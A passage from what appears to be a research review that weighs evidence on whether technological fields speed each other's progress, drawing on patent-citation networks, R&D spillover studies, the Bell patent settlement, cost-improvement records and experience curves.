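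Another bias arises when two fields influence each other within the same year. Suppose that each helps the other with a strength of 0.4, and that both have independent ups and downs of the same size. A researcher who plotted one field's growth against the other's would find a slope of 0.69 rather than 0.4, because the slope reflects the help in both directions. Pichler and colleagues avoid this bias by fitting all the fields together, with a method that allows for mutual influence. However, the method assumes that whatever else affects one field is independent of what affects the others. If investors put more money into every kind of electronics at once, the model treats the resulting growth as spillover.

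Acemoglu and colleagues used only older upstream patents, which excludes influence within the same year. This only partly solves the problem of shared booms, because a boom can last for many years. A better safeguard is to check whether prediction works equally well in both directions. If a shared boom explained everything, the fields that cite a given field should predict its patents just as well as the fields it cites do. Acemoglu and colleagues found that most of the predictive power came from the cited fields.

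Liu and Ma ran the same test on American data, with controls for each field's research spending and for each year. A 1% larger stock of upstream knowledge was associated with about 0.56% more patents, while knowledge in downstream fields had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.58 when they used only the variation in upstream research that came from tax changes, which is close to a natural experiment. Shared booms can't easily explain the result, since the estimate barely changed. They also found that the effect of an upstream patent has a half-life of about four years.

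Across many countries, Liu and Ma found a much smaller response of 0.16, or 0.23 with the tax-based method. They suggest that language, culture and unsuitable foreign technology slow the spread of knowledge across borders. The international test is also stricter because it controls for worldwide booms in particular fields, which may explain part of the difference.

Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues linked sectors by the wording of their patents as well as by citations. They measured how similar each pair of 128 sectors was from the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2021, giving more weight to terms common in some sectors but not in all. Two patents on predicting machine failures would score as similar even if neither cited the other. With citation links alone, a 1% rise in patents in the sectors linked to a given sector went with 0.12% more patents in that sector.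 They then weighted each patent by the citations it later received, to account for quality, and used both kinds of link together.

| What the estimate allows for | Response through citation links | Response through similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between sectors and ups and downs common to all | 0.11% | 0.54% |
| Shared shocks that affect some sectors more than others | 0.03% | 0.22% |
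| The sector's own past patents, inventors per firm and number of applicants | 0.01% | 0.12% |

Each figure is the response to a 1% rise in linked sectors. The second and third rows each make a separate addition to the first. Either addition removes more than half of the estimated effect, but what remains is still statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the similarity scores with random numbers to check the method, the positive effect of similar wording disappeared.

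The third test also gives a rough second estimate of how close the economy is to the threshold. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found that a 1% larger stock of a sector's own patents went with 0.88% more new ones. Adding the two spillover figures gives a total of about 1.01, which is comparable to b. The margin of error on the sector's own part is about 0.1 either way, so this estimate fits steady growth and explosive growth equally well. It differs from the first estimate in attributing about seven eighths of the total to the sector's own past work. But slowly changing series such as patent counts tend to produce a large figure for past work, whatever the cause.

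The same researchers identified the year when each sector's neighbours had their largest jump in patenting, then followed the sector for ten years. They found no systematic response over the whole period since 1976, but from 1995 onwards there was a response that lasted less than five years. That looks more like a level spillover than a lasting rise in the growth rate. Closer links to the network as a whole had a slower effect, which became significant after about five years and then kept growing.

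### Loops and rivals

Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, looked for feedback loops without using citations. They sorted patents into 121 fields and matched them to the locations of about 500,000 firms in more than 3,000 regions of 39 countries. They drew a link from one field to another if regions that specialised in the first went on to specialise in the second more often than in 1,000 randomly generated versions of the data.

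The links formed one self-reinforcing group, in which every field received a link from another member. In the early 1980s, the group consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and had about 10% of all patents. By 2010, it contained about half of the fields and almost 80% of patents, and electrical technologies had become its most important part. Most members were by then on closed loops of links, while the rest received help without returning any. Fields in the group averaged twice as many patents as other fields at the start and ten times as many by 2011.

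This is the best evidence from patents that loops have spread, but it doesn't show how strong they are. In Napolitano and colleagues' model, research doesn't get harder, so any closed loop produces exponential growth, however weak its links. With diminishing returns, a loop must also be strong enough to pass the threshold, but the network records only whether a link exists, not how strong it is. The links may also have other causes. A region building up an electronics industry will probably take up several electronic fields one after another, even if none helps the next.

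Carnabuci tested whether fields can also slow each other down. Two fields that draw on the same sources may use up the most original combinations, and they compete for the same inventors and research budgets. He measured this rivalry by the overlap in their citations. Suppose field X cites three sources 100, 50 and 60 times, and field Y cites the first 20 times and the second 90 times. They share 20 citations to the first source and 50 to the second, so the overlap is 70 out of X's 210, or one third.

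He used about two million US patents from 1975 to 1999, in five-year periods, and allowed for differences between fields and between periods. When a field's sources grew faster by one standard deviation (a typical difference between fields), its own growth rate was 29% higher. When its overlap with rival fields rose by one standard deviation, its growth rate was 4% lower. So rivalry exists but is much weaker than mutual help. Over the period, mutual help increased by about 3% a year and rivalry by about 1.5%. But rivalry declined in computing and communications and in drugs and medicine, the two areas where mutual help and patenting grew fastest.

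Carnabuci also found that growth rates tended to rise over time, but that this trend changed dramatically once he included the growth of each field's sources. He concluded that mutual help was the root cause of the rise. However, he measured the growth of a field and its sources over the same five years. If some outside cause, such as looser rules on what can be patented, sped up growth everywhere, the sources would speed up too, and their growth would account for the trend even if fields did not help each other.

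### Whether patents span more fields

Some researchers measure convergence by counting patents that belong to more than one class. A patent on a heart monitor that sends its readings to a phone, for example, may belong to both a medical and a communications class. Jung, Kim and Lee (2021), in *The nature of ICT in technology convergence*, studied 2.36 million Korean patent applications from 1970 to 2009, as Korea went from early industrial development to technological maturity. They linked two classification codes whenever both appeared on the same application, and compared the years before and after 1990.

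About 1.2 million applications, or 51%, had two or more codes. Jung and colleagues used the finest level of the international classification, which makes the share less remarkable. That level has more than 70,000 codes, so two closely related parts of the same circuit can have different ones. They found that information and communication technology (ICT) combines with other technologies more easily than any other group and has the greatest influence on convergence, but it tends to combine with technology similar to itself. They also cite earlier work that found a sharp rise around 1990 in the number of connections between ICT codes and others.

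The Korean results, like the American ones, indicate that most borrowing is local. They are evidence that technologies are used together, but they do not show whether any of the technologies improved faster.

### Changing categories and patent counts

Patent offices revise their classifications and apply the new scheme to old patents. Jung and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes patents from different decades comparable, but it also means that researchers define past fields with hindsight. When officials split an overcrowded class in two, the split itself probably creates two fast-growing fields that cite each other heavily.

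Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that they took the latest classification scheme as given. So even their forecasts from 2002 use categories that officials drew up with knowledge of later inventions. How much this matters is unclear. Carnabuci cites evidence that officials very rarely move old patents between the main US classes he used, and Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found similar spillovers with 30 broad sectors instead of 128. Broad sectors are less sensitive to small boundary changes.

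A larger problem is that patent counts are a poor measure of progress. Since 1980, American courts have allowed patents on engineered bacteria, software and business methods, and have relaxed the test of novelty, according to Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues. Applications rose and examination became less careful, which encouraged more applications for weak inventions. Such changes can raise patent counts across a group of related fields in the same years. Weighting patents by the citations they later receive, as Carnabuci and others do, gives less weight to trivial ones, but it does not measure whether a product became faster or cheaper.

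More patents can mean that progress has become harder. If each improvement needs more research than the last, a field may have to double the number of patents it files each decade to keep its products improving by 10% a year. Its patent count would then grow by about 7% a year while its speed of improvement stayed the same. An estimate of b just below 1 applies to patents, and Pichler and colleagues leave the link between patents and falling costs for future research.

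## What happens to other fields when one field gets a push

To separate spillovers from shared booms, researchers look for events that speed up research in one field for reasons unrelated to the prospects of other fields. Suppose firms A and B both work on lasers, and A's home state introduces a research tax credit while B's does not. If the credit leads A to spend 10% more on research, and B's patents then rise by 2% compared with those of similar firms, A's research is the likely cause, because the credit has no bearing on B's lasers. The spillover is about 0.2% more patents for B for every 1% more that A spends on research.

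Economists have found outside pushes of this kind in tax changes, windfall grants and the settlement of an antitrust case. They can trace the effects on other firms and fields fairly well, but they have much less evidence on whether progress there in turn speeds up the field that got the push.

### Tax breaks for research

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses changes in US federal and state tax rules that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. A firm may learn from another firm's research but also lose customers to it, and one effect can mask the other. To separate them, Bloom and colleagues measured how close firms are in technology, using the technical classes of their patents, and how close they are in sales, using the industries they sell in. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola are all close in technology.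 In sales, IBM is close to Apple because both sell personal computers, and Intel is close to Motorola because both sell semiconductors, but the two pairs are far apart.

Research by firms working on similar technology should raise a firm's patents, productivity and market value. Research by a competitor working on different technology should lower its market value but leave its patents and productivity roughly unchanged. Bloom and colleagues found both effects, and the benefit from similar firms' research was much larger than the harm from competitors'. In the published version, another $100 of research added about $55 to output across the economy, while the firm that paid for it gained about $21. An earlier draft, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010), put the economy-wide gain at $38 and the firm's gain at almost the same $21, so the economy-wide estimate is not very stable.

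The learning was mostly between firms in the same technical classes, so this is better evidence of spillovers between firms than between fields. Some help did cross classes, since the estimated spillovers grew when Bloom and colleagues also counted two classes as close if the same companies tended to work in both. They related a firm's performance to its neighbours' accumulated research, which measures the size of a level spillover but not when it fades. Outside knowledge makes a firm's existing engineers more productive, but they showed that in theory it could make hiring another engineer either more or less worthwhile. A feedback loop is weaker if the firms that receive help cut their own research.

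*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* extends the data to 2015. Spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, even though computers and the internet had spread through most of the economy. The ratio of the economy's return on R&D to the firm's own return did rise, from about 3 to about 4. Steady spillovers count against the idea that technologies increasingly speed up each other's progress, but they could still be strong enough for explosive growth.

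That ratio is a poor guide to spillover strength. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, applied two accounting methods to the same economy with the same estimates of technology spillovers. The method of Bloom and colleagues gave a ratio of 2.62, and his own gave 6.24. Most of the gap comes from how each method treats sales that an innovator takes from its rivals. Okumura argues that the older method credits the innovator with too much of that output and so overstates the innovator's private return.

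Two further findings limit what we can learn from tax changes. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides by Myers (2023), cites Daniel Wilson's estimate that a state's tax credit increases its own research by about as much as it reduces research in other states. A state credit therefore shows how knowledge spreads from one place, but it is a bad guide to what would happen if research grew everywhere. In a working paper that also uses tax credits, Colin Davison found that knowledge about new products led other firms to innovate more, but knowledge about production processes did not. If he is right, a single spillover figure for a whole field averages over very different kinds of research.

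### Grants for energy and medicine

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured how far the benefits of R&D funding in one field spread to others. They studied US Department of Energy grants of $150,000 to $1 million to small firms. Each year the department publishes about 60 topics describing inventions it wants, and firms apply under one of them. Some states automatically add 25% to 100% to any federal grant that a local firm wins. Six states did so in 2006 and sixteen in 2017. A technology whose inventors happened to live in those states therefore received extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

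To find which patents were close to a topic, Myers and Lanahan divided technology into about 10,000 patent classes and compared the wording of each topic with that of the patents in each class. If the department asked for a "giant blue laser" and only one class of patents used that phrase, they treated that class as the department's target. They then counted the patents that followed in near and distant classes, regardless of who filed them.

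| Extra patents for each $1 million of grants | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.94 | 100% |
| By the firms that received the grants | 0.75 | 26% |
| By everyone else | 2.19 | 74% |
| In classes that closely match the topic | 1.10 | 37% |
| In classes with a medium match | 1.17 | 40% |
| In classes with a weak match | 0.67 | 23% |

Other inventors filed about three patents for every one the funded firms filed, and nearly two thirds of all the extra patents lay outside the closest patent classes. One grant recipient, Subsurface Insights, began with funding to monitor contaminated ground and now supplies companies that store heat in aquifers. These results are the best evidence from an outside push that progress in one field helps others.

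The distances may be partly an artefact of the matching. In an earlier version of the analysis, reported in the US National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, each patent by a funded firm cost about $3.5 million when only close matches counted and about $1.05 million when all matches did. So roughly 70% of the funded firms' own patents were off target too. Either small firms often invent something other than what they promised, or the wording of a topic doesn't reliably indicate its field. The earlier version also found rivalry. Inventors in the same state as a funded firm filed more patents, but those in other states filed 0.57 to 0.77 fewer for each patent a funded firm produced.

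Counting patents also overstates the value of the spillover. Later patents cited the funded firms' patents more often than before, which suggests that those firms' inventions improved, and Myers's slides report no such rise for anyone else's patents. After adjusting for this, the funded firms obtained between 25% and 50% of the value, so the value created elsewhere was one to three times what they obtained. However, tracking only citations would have missed about half of the spillovers, so the citation networks in the previous section probably miss many links too.

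Medical research shows a similar pattern. Myers summarises a 2019 study of the US National Institutes of Health by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues. The agency scores grant applications but funds them by their rank within a group, so an application can win money because the others in its group were weaker. This again gives some research areas a windfall. Each extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, and half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Companies that patented more in one area did not patent less in others.

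In both cases, the researchers counted patents in the places that received help, but did not measure whether the new heat-storage patents made it easier to monitor contaminated ground, or whether progress on the second disease helped with the first. The energy patents cover only 2005 to 2017, so most of the grants had less than a decade to have an effect.

### Bell's free patents

In 1956, inventors outside the telephone business gained free access to the Bell System's patents. The US government had sued Bell, which ran most American telephone services, for shutting rivals out of the telephone equipment market. Under the settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents for free and could not enter any business except telecommunications. The order covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. About 58% of them had their main use outside telecommunications, because Bell Labs,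 the company's research arm, did basic science and had worked on radar and other projects in the Second World War. The government freed these patents only because Bell owned them, so their release had little to do with how promising they were.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the order led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In the 2017 working-paper version, they compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others that had the same publication year, technical class and number of early citations. Other companies cited both groups equally often until 1954, but cited the Bell patents 17% more from 1955, when news of the settlement was spreading. Four large companies that already had agreements to use Bell's patents did not change their behaviour, which makes a general boom in Bell's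 fields an unlikely explanation. Nearly all the extra citations came from fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles, and new or small inventors accounted for about 70% of them.

The extra citations faded by 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample had expired. The effect on the number of new patents lasted longer. By 1960, other companies were filing about 25% more patents than they otherwise would have in the narrow subclasses where Bell had freed a patent, and the gap kept widening through the 1960s. That looks more like a growth spillover than a one-time gain. This result is less secure than the citation result because the gap began to open in 1953, before the settlement. Bell had started to license the transistor in 1952, which explains part of the early rise, but the gap remained when computer patents were excluded. Bell had probably chosen promising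 subclasses to work in, and they might have pulled ahead anyway.

The Bell case also gives rare evidence on what happens to the source field. Bell itself built less on the freed patents, with about three fewer citations for every ten that others added, and it moved its research towards telephones. Telecommunications gained almost nothing from outsiders' work on Bell's patents, because Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. An outsider with a better telephone had nobody to sell it to. Progress elsewhere can therefore fail to speed up the source field even when the knowledge is free.

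Jack Morton, who led the effort to manufacture transistors at Bell, argued for sharing the transistor so that Bell could benefit from advances made elsewhere. Other companies' citations of the transistor patents rose by 52%, and the effect lasted at least 15 years. But Watzinger and colleagues did not estimate how much of the citing work helped Bell.

### The return path

The tax and grant studies show that a push to one field also helps other fields, sometimes by more than it helps the field itself. But growth is explosive only if those fields help the first one enough in return that the product of the two spillover strengths is above 1.

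A few years of data would also miss most of any return. Suppose the two identical fields from the earlier model have β at 1, spillover strengths of 0.5 in both directions and steady growth of 8% a year, and research effort in field A then rises permanently by 10%.

| Time since the push | Gain in A's level if nothing comes back | Gain in A's level with the return path | Gain in B's level |
|---|---|---|---|
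| 5 years | 3.30% | 3.32% | 0.3% |
| 20 years | 8.0% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Eventually | 10.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

After five years, the effect that returns to A through B has added only 0.02 percentage points to A, too little for any study of real technologies to detect. It eventually adds 3.3 points. Real spillovers may arrive sooner than in this model, and they arrive sooner in fields that improve faster, but the return effect always comes later than the outward effect because it has to pass through B first.

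*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth? (2025)* tests whether science (propositional knowledge, or how nature works) and technique (prescriptive knowledge, or how to do things) helped each other from 1660 to 1779. It finds no overall effect of technique on science in any twenty-year period before 1740, but a positive and statistically significant effect from 1740 onwards. Scientific instruments contributed in both of the last two periods and navigation only in the last, while instructions for trades and farming never had a clear positive effect. So technique may start to help science late, and through only a few fields. These estimates relate innovation to an index of borrowed knowledge, and a third cause, such as growing overseas trade, could have raised both. The index also can't be converted into a spillover strength to compare with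 the threshold.

An experiment on the return path would need to push each field separately. A funding agency could take many pairs of fields that use each other's results, such as lasers and computer chips, and randomly assign each pair to get extra research money for the first field, the second, or neither. The effect of laser money on chips would give one spillover strength, the effect of chip money on lasers would give the other, and their product could be compared with 1. The agency would have to continue the funding for ten or twenty years and track research spending in the unfunded field. Otherwise it could mistake new investment, or engineers moving from one field to the other, for a spillover of knowledge.

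Studies of these effects should measure a technology's speed, cost or efficiency instead of counting patents. The economist Mohamad Adhami points out that manufacturing accounts for 64% of American patents but only 10% of the country's output and productivity growth, and that patents miss inventions such as the World Wide Web and Linux.

A more direct test would fund the first field in every pair but withhold its results from the second field in half of the pairs. Any extra progress the first field made in the pairs with shared results would be the benefit it got back from the second field. No agency is likely to hide useful research for a decade, but a change in patent law or export rules could accidentally create the same comparison by closing the link between some pairs of fields but not others.

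## Improvement rates: which technologies move fastest, and whether they speed up

Records of cost and performance measure progress more directly than patent counts do. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects yearly records, mostly of unit cost, for 66 technologies in chemistry, energy, computer hardware, genomics, household goods and food. Thirteen of them, including crude oil, petrol, maize and sugar, showed no statistically significant improvement. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and nuclear electricity has become more expensive. The other 53 got cheaper, at average rates from about 1% to 57% a year.

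| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% |
| PVC plastic | 23 | 7% |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | 5% |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% |

At these rates, the cost of DNA sequencing more than halves every year, while the cost of aluminium takes about 35 years to halve. In the network models described earlier, growth rates move closer together when technologies borrow heavily from each other. A spread this wide therefore suggests that most of these technologies gain little from the fastest ones, or that their own diminishing returns are severe.

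### Fast fields have central patents

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, took 30 technologies with known improvement rates and tested which features of a technology's patents best predicted its rate. The best predictor was how central the patents are in the citation network of all US patents. Roughly, a patent is central if it lies on many of the citation chains that lead from older patents to newer ones. For example, a patent that cites 3 earlier patents and is cited by 4 later ones links 12 pairs of older and newer inventions. Patent offices now grant far more patents than they used to, so Triulzi and colleagues adjusted the centrality scores to make patents from different years comparable.

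Centrality has a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounts for about 64% of the variation in that logarithm between technologies. To check that this was not a lucky fit, Triulzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted the relationship to some of the technologies and used it to predict the improvement rates of the rest. Centrality was the most reliable predictor in these trials too.

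In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the relationship to nearly everything in the US patent system. They defined a technology as a body of inventions that serve the same function using the same scientific principles. They found each technology's patents by looking for overlaps between the American and international classification systems (MIT News). This gave 1,757 fields, and they estimated an improvement rate for each from the average centrality of its patents.

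Estimated improvement rates run from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and a field at the top of that range would more than triple its performance every year. The 20 fastest fields are all software, and the slowest are simple mechanical devices. The mean is 19%, and 82.7% of fields improve by less than 25% a year, so the typical technology improves much more slowly than the famous ones. The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the variation in these rates, which is another reason not to treat patent counts as a measure of speed.

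These rates are predictions from an equation fitted to 30 technologies, since nobody has measured performance in most of the 1,757 fields. The equation predicts the logarithm of the rate, so its errors multiply the rate instead of adding to it. If its predictions were 1.5 times the true rates, a true rate of 4% would appear as 6%, and one of 150% as 225%. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the highest figures.

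Singh and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence of spillovers, in which a field with central patents improves faster because it draws on a large stock of useful ideas from elsewhere. That is plausible, but two other explanations fit the same correlation. Fast progress could make patents central, because inventors everywhere want to build on a technology that is improving quickly. Or a technology's own properties may make it both fast-improving and well connected. A programmer, for example, can change a piece of software in an afternoon, test it at once and copy it into products in any industry, all of which is harder to do with a hinge.

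Acemoglu and colleagues found that most citations stay within a field, so a field's patents could be central mainly because its inventors build on one another's work.

Even if the spillover interpretation is right, it supports only a growth spillover, not acceleration. Each technology in the sample has one average rate for its whole history, so we cannot tell from the data whether any of them sped up. A more informative test would take fields whose patents became more central between, say, 1990 and 2005, and check whether their costs then fell faster than before.

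### Whether rates rise

Farmer and Lafond tested whether a technology's rate of improvement stays the same. In their model, the logarithm of its cost changes each year by a fixed amount, which differs between technologies, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so after a bad year the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line.

They checked the rule by using it to forecast past costs. For example, they would pretend it was 1990, calculate the average rate at which a product's cost had changed since 1985, extend that rate for up to 20 years, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every technology and every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

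If the rule is right, the average squared error of a forecast should be roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the rate, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast ten years ahead, the second term is 25 with 4 past changes and 6.25 with 16. So if rates are constant, more history should always help. If they drift, old figures are misleading, and beyond some point using more of them should make the forecasts worse.

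Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as m, the number of past years used to estimate the trend, rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as a constant rate implies. Shocks also tended to persist, so one good year was often followed by another, and their model matched the size of the errors only when it allowed for this. Some technologies broke from their trends, but too rarely and by too little to spoil the forecasts.

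At horizons beyond 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. If improvement rates commonly rose, costs would have fallen faster. Few of their records are long enough to test such forecasts, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it is fair evidence against widespread acceleration. Many forecasters assume that progress eventually slows. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, the growth curves they use most often are S-curves, which flatten as a technology nears its limit.

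Many of the test's records cover only 15 or 20 years, and a large share concern chemicals and come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Few of the figures adjust for quality, so a television that became much better at the same price counts as no progress. A constant rate also doesn't show whether effort was constant, since it may take a growing number of researchers to maintain that rate.

Slow acceleration is also hard to see in any single technology. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improve fastest also improve most erratically. When a technology's cost falls by 8% a year on average, the decline in a given year typically differs from that average by about 8 percentage points. Even if the yearly shocks are independent, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two successive ten-year averages has a standard error of about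 3.6 points, so nobody could tell from the cost record alone if the true rate rose from 8% to 10%.

Farmer and Lafond's data stop too early to show whether rates rose after 2015. By the same arithmetic, ten years of new figures for one technology would probably reveal a doubling of its rate, but not a rise of a quarter. Averaging the change across fifty technologies would cut the standard error from 3.6 points to about 0.5. That would be enough to detect an average rise of one or two points, provided that the technologies did not all suffer the same shocks. But a pandemic and a burst of inflation have moved many prices at once since 2015, so researchers would need to separate those effects from technical progress.

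### Information technology since the nineteenth century

The best evidence of a rising rate of improvement comes from computing. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of performance: how much data a cubic centimetre of storage holds, how much data a cable carries, how many calculations a machine does per second, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The technologies include punched cards, magnetic tape, optical cable, mechanical calculators and supercomputers. Each series includes only record-setting machines, so it traces the best performance available at the time.

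Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve to each series in which the growth rate is proportional to performance raised to the power −λ. The growth rate is constant if λ is zero, falls as performance improves if λ is positive, and rises if λ is negative. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so they rejected a constant growth rate.

When λ is negative, the time performance takes to double shrinks by a fixed amount every year. Suppose λ is −0.2 and performance now doubles every seven years. The doubling time then shrinks by 0.14 years each year and reaches zero in about 50 years, when performance becomes infinite. Nagy and colleagues calculated the dates at which their six curves reach infinity, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to mean much.

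This is the explosive pattern described earlier. The curve has the same equation as a single technology with constant research effort, except that λ replaces β, the measure of diminishing returns. A negative λ would then mean that each improvement made the next one easier to find. But research effort in computing was far from constant. A growing research budget can bend the line upwards for a long time even when improvements are getting harder to find, and the performance data can't separate the effect of more research from the effect of easier improvements. Nagy and colleagues mention one rising expense, the cost of a chip factory, which by one estimate was doubling every three years.

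The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with two alternatives. In Kurzweil's, the growth rate grows exponentially but never reaches infinity. In the other, growth is steady until some year, then continues at a faster steady rate. After a penalty for extra complexity, the curve with a single break scored best on five of the six measures, and Kurzweil's scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to settle which curve was right, and the researchers warned that a curve that fits past data well may not fit future data.

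Which of these curves is right matters a lot for takeoff. A single break would mean that information technology sped up once and then improved at a steady rate. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Nagy and colleagues cite, found such a break in computing speeds around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. That break would be a growth spillover from electronics and would give no reason to expect another speed-up soon. The hyperbola would mean that each gain makes the next one come sooner.

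The six measures are also not independent. Three are per-dollar versions of the other three, and storage, cables and processors all benefited from the same electronics industry. So they are better evidence about one family of technologies than about technology in general.

The finding is compatible with the constant rates in Farmer and Lafond's data. Their records for transistors, memory chips and hard disks begin after electronics had taken over and cover at most 38 years. Farmer worked on both studies, and he and Lafond note that steady exponential improvement may be only an approximation that holds for 50 years or less.

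*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) extends the search for rising rates to weapons and finds a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, over about 800 years. The trend appears in a score that combines several attributes of each weapon, but not in kinetic energy, an obvious measure of a projectile's power. Searching for the combination of attributes that gives the most regular trend makes it easier to find one, so the result would be more convincing if the same formula worked for weapons left out of the search. Population, trade and the number of inventors also grew faster and faster over those centuries, which could have sped up gunmaking with or without more help from other technologies.

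### Experience curves and the passage of time

So far, cost has depended only on time. An experience curve ties it to cumulative production instead:

cost = c₀ / Z^w

Here Z is cumulative production, or experience, and c₀ is the cost of the first unit. The exponent w sets the learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls each time Z doubles. The 20% curve in the opening section has a w of 0.32, since 2^−0.32 is 0.80. Early studies of aircraft factories made 20% the standard figure, though Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) say in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that those early examples were almost certainly a biased sample.

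If production grows at a constant percentage rate for long enough, cumulative production grows at the same rate. Under an experience curve, cost then falls by a constant percentage every year, just as it would under a time trend. With steady growth, the two models therefore give identical forecasts, and nobody can tell them apart from the data.

Uneven production would help to separate them, but cumulative production grows much more smoothly than annual production, because one year's boom or slump hardly changes a total built up over decades. If production grows by 10% a year on average, with yearly swings of 10 percentage points around that figure, a formula that Lafond and colleagues derived gives swings of only about 2.2 points in the growth of cumulative production.

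Lafond and colleagues compared experience-curve and time-trend forecasts for 51 technologies, nearly the same set as Farmer and Lafond's. They gave the experience curve an advantage by assuming that forecasters knew future production exactly. It still did only slightly better than the time trend, mostly at long horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction. An earlier comparison by Nagy, Farmer and others, described by MIT News, also found the two methods nearly equally accurate.

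Some of the fitted curves are implausible as descriptions of learning. For American milk, where the data track performance rather than cost, Lafond and colleagues found an exponent of 2.6, or an 83% improvement per doubling of cumulative output. The dairy industry had already produced so much milk that its cumulative output grew by less than 1% a year, while performance improved by about 2% a year. The curve attributes all of that improvement to the small increase in experience. A more natural explanation is that farmers benefited from changes such as better breeding, feed and machinery, which had little to do with how much milk they had already produced.

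Another problem is that low costs attract buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model by Nordhaus in which cost depends on both experience and outside progress, while sales depend on price. Suppose that experience has no effect and outside progress cuts a product's cost by 5% a year. Suppose also that sales would grow by 10% a year at a fixed price, and that each 1% cut in price adds another 1%, so sales grow by 15%. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find that cost falls by 5% for every 15% of growth, which gives an exponent of one third and a learning rate of 21%. That is very close to the standard figure, but subsidising production would not bring the cost down, because experience has no effect on it.

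### Military production in the Second World War

Wartime production data help get around both problems. The United States decided how many aircraft, ships and vehicles to order based more on battlefield needs than on prices. Production also rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so experience and time did not move together as closely as they usually do. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

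Steady outside progress could also explain a labour requirement that falls after the peak, so data on one vehicle cannot settle the question. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three large datasets: 152 monthly series on the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles, unit costs at two dates for more than 500 military products, and price indices for the army's contracts. In each, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with time alone. They also allowed for prior production of similar goods, since a firm that had been making trucks for years already had relevant experience.

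| | Labour per unit | Unit costs | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall per month | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Learning rate, ignoring time | 16% | 7% | 12% |
| Learning rate, allowing for a time trend | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Share of the fall that goes with time alone | 33% | 60% | 54% |

In every dataset, the learning rate shrinks once the researchers include a time trend. In the second, it shrinks by almost half. They concluded overall that experience and outside progress contributed about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also finds roughly similar contributions. The contract-price estimates are the weakest because they rest on only seven series, and neither effect is clearly different from zero when both causes are in the equation. The learning rates also varied a lot between products, so the averages are a poor guide to any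 particular one.

The share that goes with time includes more than borrowing from other fields. The researchers mention both knowledge from other industries and general improvements in a country's institutions. In a war, the trend would also include any gains that all factories made together, such as from new machinery that the government paid for. New machinery is a serious complication in the labour data, because a factory with more machines needs fewer hours per aircraft even if nobody has learned anything. A study by the economist Peter Thompson, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite, found that earlier work on Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the war, had greatly overestimated learning for this reason.

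They also cite Bahk and Gort (1993), who followed individual factories and recorded how new their machines were. Once Bahk and Gort allowed for this, the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed. Factories usually buy their machines from other industries, so part of what looks like progress with time may be spillover from those industries through the equipment. Cost records alone do not identify which supplier it came from.

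### What a neighbour adds to an experience curve

We can work out what borrowing should look like in such a record by adding a second technology's experience to the formula:

cost = c₀ / (Z₁^w · Z₂^x)

Z₁ is the product's own cumulative production, and Z₂ is the cumulative production of a neighbour, such as a maker of components or machine tools. The exponent x measures how much the neighbour's experience lowers the product's cost.

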